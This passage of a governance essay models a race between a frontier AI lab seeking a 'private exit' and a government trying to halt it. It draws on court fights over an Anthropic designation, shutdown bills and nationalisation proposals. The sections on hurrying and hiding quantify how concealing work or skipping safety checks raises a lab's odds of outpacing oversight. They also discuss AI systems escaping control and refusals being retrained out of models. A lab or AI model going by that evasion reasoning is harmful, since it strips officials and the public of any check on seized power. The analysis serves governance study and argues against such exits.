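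In late November 2026, nearly nine months after the Anthropic designation, its legality was still uncertain. The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Lin's preliminary injunction both stood, and the government's appeal against the injunction was on hold until the D.C. case was decided. On 18 November the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Requests for rehearing usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

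### Courts can buy time for either side

A court can issue an order that a government lacks the power to give on its own, as in the two publication cases. It can also help enforce an order, because a lab that defies a judge risks heavy fines and its executives risk jail. But in most of the disputes above, someone asked the court to stop the government.

| Dispute | Request | First interim decision | Final ruling | Who mostly had their way meanwhile |
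|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | Stop the government | 1 day | 55 days | Government |
| Pentagon Papers | Stop newspapers | Same day | 15 days | Government, against the *Times* |
| *The Progressive* | Stop a magazine | About 1 day | None | Government |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop the government | 23 days | 177 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Washington | Stop the government | 36 days | 206 days | Government |

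Each period starts with the disputed order or designation, except in the publication cases, where it starts with the government's request. The ruling that took 206 days could still change on rehearing.

The government's position held for most of the litigation in four of the five disputes, including the two it finally lost in the Supreme Court. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a lab could not easily use lawsuits to delay government action until it was too late. Judges are wary of overruling officials on national security at short notice, and their priority is to prevent irreparable harm. Both sides could claim they faced such harm, since a few more weeks of research might produce something irreversible, while a pause could cost the lab its lead for good.

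A lab planning a private exit would have trouble making that second argument openly. Anthropic supported its request to Lin with sworn statements from several people, which are now in the court record. A lab near a decisive strategic advantage would have to describe what it stood to lose, and doing so honestly would probably persuade the judge to side with the government. The lab could cite lost revenue instead, but that did not persuade the D.C. Circuit.

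Still, one success could be enough. A judge may doubt the government's account, especially if officials have a record of attacking the company or rely on a law that plainly doesn't fit. A restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days. At the takeoff speeds estimated earlier, 14 days would give a lab six weeks' worth of progress in the middle case and about four months' worth in the fast case.

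A preliminary injunction can last much longer. Lin's was in force for nearly five months before her final judgment, and a fast takeoff would be over in four. A lab would probably have to wait about three weeks to get one. It could continue its research during that time if officials had only restricted its exports or customers, but not if they had cut off its computing power.

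## Which side would be faster?

The government has an advantage over the lab because the lab has to complete both takeoff and conversion, while the government can win by interrupting either one. But an interruption may be temporary, and a lab that got its computers back after a month would be delayed by only that month.

### A race with invented numbers

A simple model with invented inputs shows how much each advantage matters. The lab's two stages, takeoff and conversion, take an average of six months each, and all the state's steps together take an average of three months. Every duration follows an *exponential distribution*, so the chance of finishing in the next week is the same however long the work has already taken. Real projects rarely behave like this, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

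If a stage takes the lab T months on average and the state needs S months on average, the lab finishes that stage first with probability

$$\frac{1/T}{1/T + 1/S} = \frac{S}{S+T}$$

With T at 6 and S at 3, the lab's chance of finishing the first stage before the state acts is 3/9, or one third. Its chance in the second stage is the same, because in this model the time the state has already spent brings it no closer to acting. The lab's chance of completing both stages first is therefore (1/3)² = 1/9, or about 11%.

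Suppose the lab hides its work perfectly for six months, and the state's three months begin only after that. Each stage takes the lab six months on average. Under the exponential assumption, the probability that the lab has finished neither stage when the six months end is 1/e, or 36.8%, and the probability that it has finished exactly one is the same.

| Lab's position after six hidden months | Probability | Chance of winning from there | Contribution |
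|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage finished | 36.8% | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Takeoff finished | 36.8% | 33.3% | 12.3% |
| Both stages finished | 26.4% | 100% | 26.4% |
| **Total** | | | **42.8%** |

A faster lab, whose stages average two months each, has a 60% chance of winning a single stage and a 36% chance of winning both. If it also has six hidden months before anyone starts looking, it has an 80.1% chance of finishing both stages in that time, a 14.9% chance of having one left and a 5.0% chance of having two left. Its overall chance of winning is 80.1% + 14.9% × 0.6 + 5.0% × 0.36, or about 91%.

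| | State can notice from the first day | State notices nothing for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stages of six months | 11% | 43% |
| Lab stages of two months | 36% | 91% |

Hiding for six months helps the slower lab more than tripling its speed would. Concealment can therefore matter as much as takeoff speed, though most of the debate is about takeoff. The slower lab also benefits because the hidden period is guaranteed. If the state could notice from the first day but took nine months on average, the average total delay would be the same, but the slower lab's chance would be (9/15)², or 36%, instead of 43%.

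The model so far assumes that an order ends the race. Suppose instead that half of all orders fail, because a judge blocks them or officials give in, and that the lab then resumes the stage it was on. Let *p* be the chance that the slower lab eventually completes a stage, with no hidden period. It finishes first one third of the time. The other two thirds of the time the state stops it, but half of those orders fail and the contest starts again, so

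$$p = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot p$$

This gives *p* = 1/2, which raises the lab's chance of completing both stages from 11% to 25%. The 25% is probably too high, since officials who have stopped the lab once should need less than three months to do it again. The lab can also lose its lead during a pause if its rivals keep working. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, slightly longer than the typical leading model has recently stayed in front.

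### The race with the estimated times

The estimates reached earlier for each step can replace the invented numbers.

| Step | Short | Middle | Long | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 4 months | 12 months | 36 months | Models of automated AI research |
| Conversion | 6 months | none given | 60 months | Judgment, with today's training and construction times |
| Detection | 2 weeks | 3 months | 12 months | Reporting rules, the incidents of 2026 and Covid-19 |
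| Executive reaction | 2 days | 1 month | 6 months | Past emergency interventions |

The last two rows add up to a response time of 16 days for a quick state, four months for a typical state and 18 months for a slow one. The next table shows which side would finish first, and by how much, if every step took exactly its estimated time. Each cell also gives, as a percentage, the lab's chance of winning if the estimates are averages and the actual times vary as in the model above, with the state's whole response treated as one step.

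| Takeoff and conversion | Lab's total | Quick state (16 days) | Typical state (4 months) | Slow state (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, short | 10 months | State by 9½ months (under 1%) | State by 6 months (20%) | **Lab by 8 months (61%)** |
| Middle, short | 18 months | State by 17½ months (under 1%) | State by 14 months (10%) | Tie (45%) |
| Slow, short | 42 months | State by 41½ months (under 1%) | State by 38 months (4%) | State by 24 months (25%) |
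| Fast, long | 64 months | State by 63½ months (under 1%) | State by 60 months (3%) | State by 46 months (19%) |
| Middle, long | 72 months | State by 71½ months (under 1%) | State by 68 months (2%) | State by 54 months (14%) |
| Slow, long | 96 months | State by 95½ months (under 1%) | State by 92 months (under 1%) | State by 78 months (8%) |

The state leads in 16 of the 18 combinations. The lab leads in one, in which its takeoff is fast, its conversion is short, and the government takes a year to notice and another six months to act. The government falls behind in that case mainly because it notices late. If officials noticed after three months and took another six to act, they would still act a month before this lab finished. If they noticed after a year and acted a month later, they would be three months too late.

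Even the one case in which the lab would be faster is doubtful. The six-month conversion assumed that officials either consented quickly or already relied heavily on AI. A government can't consent to something it hasn't noticed, so the lab's best case requires a government that relies heavily on AI and still fails for a year to see what the leading lab has built. That could happen, but only in a narrow set of circumstances.

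The combinations are not equally likely, and forecasters disagree about the takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 60% chance of a takeoff within a year if a lab fully automates its research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives lower odds of a fast takeoff. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of an AI that can replace a lab's whole coding staff, and a 60% chance that it follows within three years. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Lifland's starts from an earlier point, when AI can do all the coding but might still choose experiments badly. In the *AI Futures Model*'s median case, better research judgement alone does not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings speed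 up in 38% of the model's simulations.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also argues that a private company that built the first AI with general human-level ability would be less likely to end up ruling the world than a single government or a group of governments that did so. The reason it gives is that the company's own government can monitor it and, if necessary, take control. The monitoring is the weakest part of this argument, since American officials mostly see what the labs choose to show them.

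The short online post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* argues that analysts overestimate the legal obstacles to controlling a lab, since governments change or ignore laws when a matter seems urgent. Truman's seizure of the steel mills supports this. But bending the law speeds up a government's response only after officials have understood the problem.

### Would the order still work?

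In the table, the state is in time if it acts before the lab's position is secure. But the lab may be able to refuse an order before then, so a stricter test is whether the state acts before the takeoff ends.

| Takeoff | Quick state | Typical state | Slow state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (4 months) | 3½ months early | Same day | 14 months late |
| Middle (12 months) | 11½ months early | 8 months early | 6 months late |
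| Slow (36 months) | 35½ months early | 32 months early | 18 months early |

In a fast takeoff, a typical government's order would arrive just as the lab's AI became far more capable than human researchers. The order would probably still work, because the lab would depend on the public grid and would not yet have checked its new system. But a reckless lab could skip the checks and ask the AI to help it resist.

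The state's advantage is also smaller if conversion can take much less than six months. Someone who expects superhuman AI to disable a government's means of enforcement within weeks might put conversion at one month. A lab with a fast takeoff would then need five months, against four for a typical state, and its chance in the model would be 40%. Small errors in either estimate could reverse the result. Much of the disagreement about private exits is therefore over whether a lab could turn superior AI into power without waiting for factories or other people.

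### Human decisions do not speed up with technology

Officials cannot work faster just because the lab does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. If everything sped up equally, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

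But not everything would speed up equally. People would think, talk and learn at their old pace, and many institutions would keep their old schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a better comparison, in which the century brings the same technology at the usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would make worse decisions, because they would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to respond.

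The American political calendar shows how rigid such schedules can be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They could not take control until January, a delay half as long as a fast takeoff. The new majority also had not settled who would handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel that would have taken over part of their jurisdiction.

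In a fast takeoff, a government order that took a month to prepare would also be out of date when it was issued, because the lab's AI would have gained nine months' worth of progress in the meantime. If progress keeps accelerating, the lab would gain even more during a later delay of the same length. GovAI calculates that, if returns to research stay at the levels found in past data and nothing else slows progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

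The same argument applies to the lab, though less during the takeoff, when AI does most of its work. During conversion the lab has to deal with suppliers, regulators, soldiers and voters, who don't speed up either. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds that physical experiments take time that no amount of intelligence can remove. So a faster takeoff helps the lab only up to a point. Even if the takeoff were instant, the lab would need six months for a short conversion, and a typical state would act two months before the lab finished.

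### Congress and the courts

The table uses the executive's speed, but Congress might be much slower. The next table starts with three months for detection and adds the time until different laws took effect.

| Type of lawmaking | Total, including detection | Lab combinations already finished |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law in a visible crisis (about 18 days) | under 4 months | None of 6 |
| US atomic energy law of 1946 (17 months) | 20 months | 2 of 6 |
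| EU AI Act (63 months) | 66 months | 4 of 6 |

Congress can therefore act before a lab secures its lead, but only if it treats the problem as an emergency. At the pace of the EU's AI Act, Congress would be slower than even a lab that had to build its own chip factory after a fast takeoff.

Legislators could avoid the race by passing a law before a takeoff begins. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that in November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed letting California officials halt a model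 immediately, with a court reviewing the order afterwards. The state legislature would have to approve the plan.

Such a law could cut the reaction time from a month to a few days, but it would do little to improve detection. The Californian proposal also requires compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. A lab whose AI behaved well could go through an entire takeoff without giving officials that evidence.

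Courts mostly affect whether an order lasts. Suppose a typical state faces a lab with a fast takeoff and a short conversion, and officials stop all the lab's work at the end of month four, with six months of conversion still to do. Three weeks later a judge blocks the order, and the injunction holds for five months, about as long as the one Anthropic won in San Francisco. If the government then wins, it regains control with only about a month of the lab's work left, and a second successful lawsuit might give the lab time to finish. But in most of the disputes described earlier, the government's position stayed in force while the case was in court.

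### What the model leaves out

The model treats the two sides' times as independent, but faster progress is easier to see. Employees notice when a month's work takes a day, and a lab may suddenly want far more computing power. In the model, only the ratio of the two sides' speeds matters, so a lab gains from speed only to the extent that it can speed up without attracting attention. If a lab triples its speed and the government therefore notices and responds three times as quickly, the lab's chance stays at 11%.

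*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* gives reasons why outsiders might or might not notice AI speeding up research. The speedup will be slight, then modest, before it becomes dramatic, which should give outsiders some warning. But it could happen inside labs, where outsiders can't see it, and a short takeoff leaves less time for leaks and quarterly reports. A faster takeoff could therefore be either more or less visible, although greater visibility seems more likely in a lab with thousands of employees.

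The state can also act before it is ready to issue a single decisive order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) described the federal arrangements for reviewing models as a de facto licensing system. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 2026) argued that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility. Government security staff sent to keep spies out of a lab would also learn a good deal about its work.

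Small steps like these can change the odds more than a dramatic order can, because they help officials detect a takeoff sooner. In the model, a lab with a fast takeoff and a short conversion has a 20% chance of securing its lead before governments act. That falls to 3% if officials already understand the lab's work on the first day of the takeoff and need only a month to act. Officials could move closer to that speed by agreeing on a warning sign in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers, though a lab might respond by hiding the relevant figures.

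Officials may also use AI, which could read a lab's reports, compare them with the lab's electricity use and draft an order overnight. GovAI recommends bringing AI safely into government and writing emergency plans in advance. In 2025, however, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. They also expect officials to distrust even good advice if they dislike it. An official would still have to read the advice and sign the order.

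The lab would have better AI than the government, since it could keep its newest model to itself. The government would probably buy its AI from the same few companies, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that officials could come to depend on those companies for critical operations. AI might help officials draft an order faster, but this dependence might make them more reluctant to sign it. If the leading lab's own model advised them on whether to stop the lab, they would also have to consider whether the advice favored the lab.

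## What follows if the lab is faster, and if the state is?

If a lab finished its takeoff and conversion before officials acted, nobody outside it could stop it at the decisive moment. The only remaining checks would be its own leaders and staff, its charter and its AI systems.

Some of these checks were tested at OpenAI in November 2023, when its non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the directors who had removed him. Despite the board's legal authority, the staff had leverage because the company could not work without them.

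A lab that has automated its research can do without most of its staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading lab, expects automation to shift power towards a shrinking group of executives. Employees would then lose their leverage during a takeoff, when they might most need it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) compares a fast takeoff to a military campaign, in which commanders must rely on their judgement because nobody can write regulations quickly enough. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) The faster things move, he argues, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the few people in key positions. A lab picks those people years before the takeoff and mostly for other reasons, such as their talent for raising money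 or running research.

The people deciding whether to go ahead would also be the ones with the most to gain from it, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to a chief executive alone. But a lab can't invent a better procedure in the middle of a takeoff, because each check needs something in place beforehand.

| Check | What the lab would need beforehand | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
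| Directors | A right to inspect internal models, and a level of capability at which they must vote | They rely on executives to tell them what the models can do. |
| Staff | Access to records of how leaders use the models, and a protected way to tell officials | Few employees remain, and those few are loyal. |
| Charter | Conditions that an outsider can verify | The lab's owners amend it, or its leaders decide that the conditions don't apply. |
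| AI systems | Training to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the chief executive | Leaders retrain the model, or the training never worked. |

The AI itself is the least familiar of these checks. In jhallard's fictional scenario, officials obtain a model and find that it refuses some of their requests even with no filter around it. The same feature could restrain a lab's leaders. An executive could switch off a filter in minutes, but would need engineers to train refusals out of the model, and one of them might object. Once AI does that training instead of engineers, the protection depends on a second AI refusing to help.

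If a lab moves fast, governments will have to act before the evidence is clear. They would do better to use weak evidence to justify milder steps, such as sending in inspectors, and to save a full halt for stronger evidence. Suppose failing to stop a real private takeover would be 100 times as bad as halting a lab needlessly. (The ratio is invented, but most people who take the danger seriously would put it higher.) On that ratio alone, officials should order a halt whenever they think the chance of a takeover is above about 1%. But a government that shut down companies over every 1% suspicion would soon lose its credibility in court, and probably the next election.

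### Why a lab would hurry and hide

A lab that expects the government to intervene can improve its odds of finishing first by skipping safety checks or concealing its work. In the race model used earlier, a lab with a four-month takeoff and a six-month conversion has a 20% chance of finishing before a typical state, which takes four months to respond. Skipping the two months of safety checks cuts the conversion to four months. If the lab hides its work well enough that officials take a year to notice it instead of three months, the state's total response time rises from four months to 13.

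| | State notices in 3 months | State notices in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lab checks its AI | 20% | 52% |
| Lab skips the checks | 25% | 58% |

Concealment helps the lab far more than skipping the checks, which adds only five or six percentage points and makes the lab more likely to lose control of its AI and so secure nothing. If an AI that has passed its checks still has a 10% chance of escaping control, the lab's overall chance of success against the quicker state is 90% of 20%, or 18%. Skipping the checks would raise that chance only if the unchecked AI had less than a 28% chance of escaping, since 72% of 25% is also 18%. For the well-hidden lab the limit is lower, at about 20%, because it is under less time pressure.

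These limits rest on the assumption that losing control of the AI is no worse than the government shutting down the lab, but for everyone outside the lab it would be vastly worse. Even the lab's leaders should prefer a shutdown, but they may convince themselves that the unchecked AI is safer than it is, especially if they think a careless rival is four months behind.

The events of June 2026 probably strengthened the incentive to conceal. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that the government may in effect have punished Anthropic for trying to warn officials about its models, because the warnings made the models look more dangerous than comparable ones. The post is explicitly low-confidence, and the administration gave other reasons for the export-control order. But other labs may draw that lesson whether or not it is true.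 In *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen listed "reticent, quiet CEOs" among those who had gained status from the order.

Secrecy also makes the AI less safe. Outsiders found the flaw in Fable's safeguards and rejected the first fix, but a hidden model gets no such scrutiny. The lab's own testers, however good, share its assumptions and work to its deadline. If they missed a flaw, the first outsiders to discover it would be officials who hadn't known the system existed and had no plan for dealing with it.

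A fast exit could therefore succeed against the government and still end in disaster. A slower lab that worked openly would be less likely to finish first but more likely to end up with an AI that did what the lab wanted.

### Could a private exit be justified?

One can defend the private exit without claiming that a company ought to rule the world. The case is more persuasive if the lab does as little as possible: it uses its lead to slow down and finish its safety work, stops only projects that might kill everyone, and then hands all further decisions to a wider group. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* describes the first part, a safety-focused lab that gains a real lead and then slows down, as a leading story of how AI could turn out well.

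The defender can add that the alternatives are bad. If the responsible lab holds back, a reckless one may finish a few months later. If the government takes over, the technology goes to people who already command an army, and they might use it in secret. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project while it was under way, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. People don't expect someone to ask permission before pulling a stranger from a burning car. If the danger from AI were as immediate and certain, it would be hard to condemn a lab for ending it.

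But anyone can see that a car is on fire, whereas in a takeoff the lab would be the only witness to the emergency and would also gain power from it. Billions of people would live with the result, but they couldn't check whether the danger had been real, whether the lab had chosen the mildest remedy, or whether it would keep its promise to hand over power. They couldn't vote the lab out either, and once its position was secure, that promise would depend entirely on its continued goodwill.

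The defender's best answer is that no existing government has the world's consent either. Americans make up about 4.2% of humanity, and their president's decision would bind everyone else as much as a company's would. This is true, and it counts against a purely American exit of any kind. Still, Americans can remove a president, courts can overrule one, and other states can object through treaties and embassies, while a lab offers outsiders none of these options.

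The comparison with a rescue also works only if there was no time to ask the public. That might be true of a lab that stumbled on a way to prevent an imminent catastrophe, but a lab that had planned a private exit for years would have had time to ask. Its leaders presumably kept quiet because they expected people to refuse.

### If the state is faster

On the estimates above, the state would usually act first. A lab that had planned to finish alone would then face officials who had just discovered it was hiding something from them, with no agreement about what should happen next. It would have done better to prepare for a kind of state involvement it could accept. For example, it could offer the government early access to its models in return for commitments to tell Congress about them, to let a court review any order, and not to have any model trained to obey a single official.

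Some executives already have doubts about building AGI privately. Altman has said it might be better if the work "were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

The danger of concentrated power would remain even if officials stopped the lab. If they took over its AI, the advantage would pass to whoever commands the state. In the United States that is the president, who, unlike the lab's chief executive, already has armed forces. Those forces could use AI in place of soldiers, which is one of the dangers raised in the report on AI-enabled coups. A president could also invoke national security to keep the project secret from most of Congress, as Roosevelt did with the Manhattan Project.

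A government can avoid some of this by halting a lab's work instead of taking over the lab. A halt means the AI is switched off, or at least not developed further, so nobody gains the advantage immediately. The June order was a partial halt, since it cut off Anthropic's customers and foreign staff but did not put the government in charge of the models.

But halting one lab works only while its competitors stay behind. If the next lab is four months behind, it can catch up during a four-month halt, and officials then have to stop it too. Halting every American lab would still leave foreign labs free to continue. In early 2026 jhallard estimated that American labs led Chinese ones by about seven months, so a national halt longer than that would probably give up the lead unless China stopped too. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the controls on Fable were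 similarly hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

A halt can also turn into something closer to control. Commerce ended the first stage of the June order by letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). A government that decides who may use the best AI has a good deal of power over companies that need it, even if it never runs the model. It may acquire that power without much debate. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that separate enforcement decisions, some made by private letter, can gradually add up to a system of rules that nobody designed.

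### Could a state run a lab it had seized?

Soon after the June order, Cowen published a list of limits on what the American government could do to the labs. One was that it could not run them effectively if it nationalised them. He had the ordinary AI industry of 2026 in mind, and several of the limits would weaken during a takeoff.

| Cowen's limit | Would it still apply in a takeoff? |
|---|---|
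| The government needs the main companies to stay in business and wants their share offerings to go reasonably well. | Less. A president who saw a threat to the state could accept large losses for investors. |
| The labs need foreign researchers and foreign customers. | Customers yes, at least for revenue. Researchers matter less once AI does their work. |
| American multinationals need top AI systems in their offices abroad. | Yes, but officials could keep older models running for them. |
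| The government wants to use access to AI as a source of influence abroad. | Yes, and the influence would be worth more. |
| The United States needs to stay ahead of China. | Yes. This is the strongest reason for a takeover instead of a halt. |
| Restrictions must be enforceable, and a rule limiting access to US citizens is not. | Less, if officials control the data centres themselves. |
| The government cannot run the labs effectively. | This depends on how much of the work AI can do. |
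| Open models keep improving. | Yes, though they would fall further behind an automated lab. |

Cowen correctly guessed how the June dispute would end. He thought the government would probably strengthen its own systems and then allow the model's return, perhaps with extra safeguards. He expected the same confrontation to recur, with both sides weaker each time. He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, as he disclosed in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, but his doubts about the state's ability to run AI predate the order. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he argued in March that the government could build an atomic bomb through top-down control, but that private companies had built the strongest AI models, even in China.

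The essay by jhallard explains in more detail why a seized lab might fall apart. Much of what a lab knows is *tacit*, meaning that its researchers use it every day but have never written it down, so nobody can confiscate it. They often cannot explain why one training run works and another disappoints. They can also leave whenever they like, because California does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. Replacing them is also hard. Meta offered some researchers pay worth tens of millions of dollars but had not rejoined the leading labs when jhallard wrote the essay.

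In jhallard's scenario, the government first obtains a lab's existing model, which falls behind the best alternatives within three months. Officials then force the lab to retrain a newer model without its refusals. The retraining takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four key researchers resign over the following month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors become alarmed, and the government guarantees the lab's debts in return for seats on the board. Security clearances divide the workforce by who may talk about a project. By the end, officials control a company that is no longer at the frontier.

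The scenario is a thought experiment that assumes a hostile takeover of one company while its competitors keep operating. In the past, managers usually stayed when a government took control of their firm. But many AI researchers could easily move to a better-paid job at a competitor, unlike a steelworker who disliked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

Andrew Curran, who comments on AI developments online, replied to Cowen that automated research would remove the need for the present staff. A state that seized a lab after that point would get the AI systems that do the research along with the buildings. Jhallard accepts much of this. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people stops working when officials put pressure on it, but one that depends on 15 executives and an automated research programme is more like a defence contractor, and Washington has decades of experience with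 those. The government might therefore do best to wait, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". Nobody knows whether the last 50 or so researchers will be replaceable.

Cowen and Curran are largely describing seizures at different times. On the estimates above, a typical state would act about four months into a takeoff, so it would seize a lab that could already make progress without its researchers. Cowen's objection is much stronger against a seizure before the takeoff. In August 2026 AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a government that drove away the people responsible for the rest would have stopped most of the work.

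Even after full automation, though, the state would need people to check the AI. Progress might continue without the old staff, but officials would have to judge whether the system's claims about its own safety were true, without relying on the system itself. In jhallard's scenario, the first researchers to resign are probably senior alignment specialists, because they have strong convictions and the state has interfered most directly with their work. They would also be the hardest people for a government to do without, because a state that lost them could run a very productive lab and still not control its AI.

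### The case for and against public control

The 2026 debate over public ownership was mostly about who could be trusted with AI, and much less about takeoffs. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a few owners hold something like a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public cannot see inside their companies and can only guess whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. He points out that a senior researcher at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that people with such views keep building it. He calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and wants the state to seize the companies without compensating their owners.

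Ackerman proposes to use the Defense Production Act, but it no longer lets the government requisition property. The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, so Congress could not enact his whole plan through ordinary legislation. He worries that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, but confiscation would give the labs' technology to the executive branch, which commands the security agencies. His argument that private owners lack accountability is much stronger than his argument that the executive branch would be more accountable.

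In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) offer a milder version. They would wait for the companies to fail financially and then split each in two. Research would go to something like the existing national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Staff would earn civil service pay, and anyone who wanted more could leave. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

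That plan would be slow, and it deliberately gives up the race. Schneier and Sanders want the public labs to make AI useful to society and regard the pursuit of AGI as fanciful. If they are right, there will be no takeoff for a state to interrupt. But a state that waits for bankruptcy would probably act too late if they are wrong, because a lab close to a decisive advantage is unlikely to run out of investors.

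Adam Thierer makes the case against any form of state ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes outright nationalisation, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies, and the smaller stakes that officials in the Trump administration have discussed with the labs. He makes four main arguments:

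- Competition discovers which ideas work, and officials would replace it with reviews and licences.
- Companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. Regulators would come to protect the firms they depend on, as they did with American airlines until Congress deregulated fares and routes.
- The United States would lose the private investment and experimentation that put it ahead of other countries.
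- Officials could shape what AI tells people, and so use it for censorship or propaganda.

Thierer's recent evidence of political interference is that the Trump administration used its special rights over U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An administration that can keep a steel plant open could also pressure a lab to change its model's answers. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* raises the same concern about a government-built model, whose designers might weight the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* more heavily depending on who was in power.

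In his argument from competition, Thierer assumes that there is still competition to protect. A lab that made a successful private exit would end that competition as completely as a state monopoly would, and the lab's executives could shape what AI tells people with even less supervision. Thierer's reasons for opposing government control are therefore also reasons to oppose a private exit. He prefers broad taxes and general rules to public ownership, but Congress might not have time to pass them during a takeoff.

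### Could wider ownership keep the state out?

In 2014, Nick Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project close to takeoff. In 2025, he proposed a model to make that less likely, which he called *open global investment*. Under this model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including citizens and governments of rival countries. A single country might own up to 20% of a company. The host government still regulates the company and can stop it from developing more advanced models until it meets safety standards, but promises not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

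Promises like these are easy to break, so Bostrom suggests ways to make them harder to break. The company could keep some data centres and copies of its models abroad, where the host could not seize them, and treaties could protect foreign investors. He also describes a system in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signals that keep the data centres running. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed signals from any four, no single country could shut them down by withholding its signal, but six acting together could.

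He puts more weight on self-interest. Defence contractors protect themselves from expropriation by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. But an AGI company would create few jobs relative to its value and might be blamed for destroying many, so voters could be glad to see it seized. If pension funds, politicians and foreign governments all owned shares, many influential people would lose money from a seizure and try to prevent it.

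Bostrom also claims that his model would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is

$$G = 1 - p$$

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they all owned an AI project equally, the global Gini coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96. Bostrom guesses that the coefficient for stock ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

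The gap is small, and the upper figure assumes perfectly equal influence among Americans, which Bostrom admits is optimistic. More importantly, the comparison treats money and votes as equivalent. Under nationalisation a poor American would have as many votes as a rich one, while in the company he describes, a person's influence would depend on how many shares they could afford. His example also includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, so the founders could keep control even if the profits were widely spread. He concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less in an American state project.

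Bostrom's governance model would give people less influence in a fast takeoff. Shareholders usually vote once a year, and executives might make every decision that matters before the next vote. Bostrom recognises that ordinary regulation would also be too slow, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company or setting up a board to monitor it continuously. Those measures would help officials notice a takeoff, but the protections against expropriation could stop officials from doing much about it. If a government cannot seize the copies of an AI system that a lab keeps abroad, it cannot be sure of halting work on them either. Every extra copy also gives spies another chance to steal the system.

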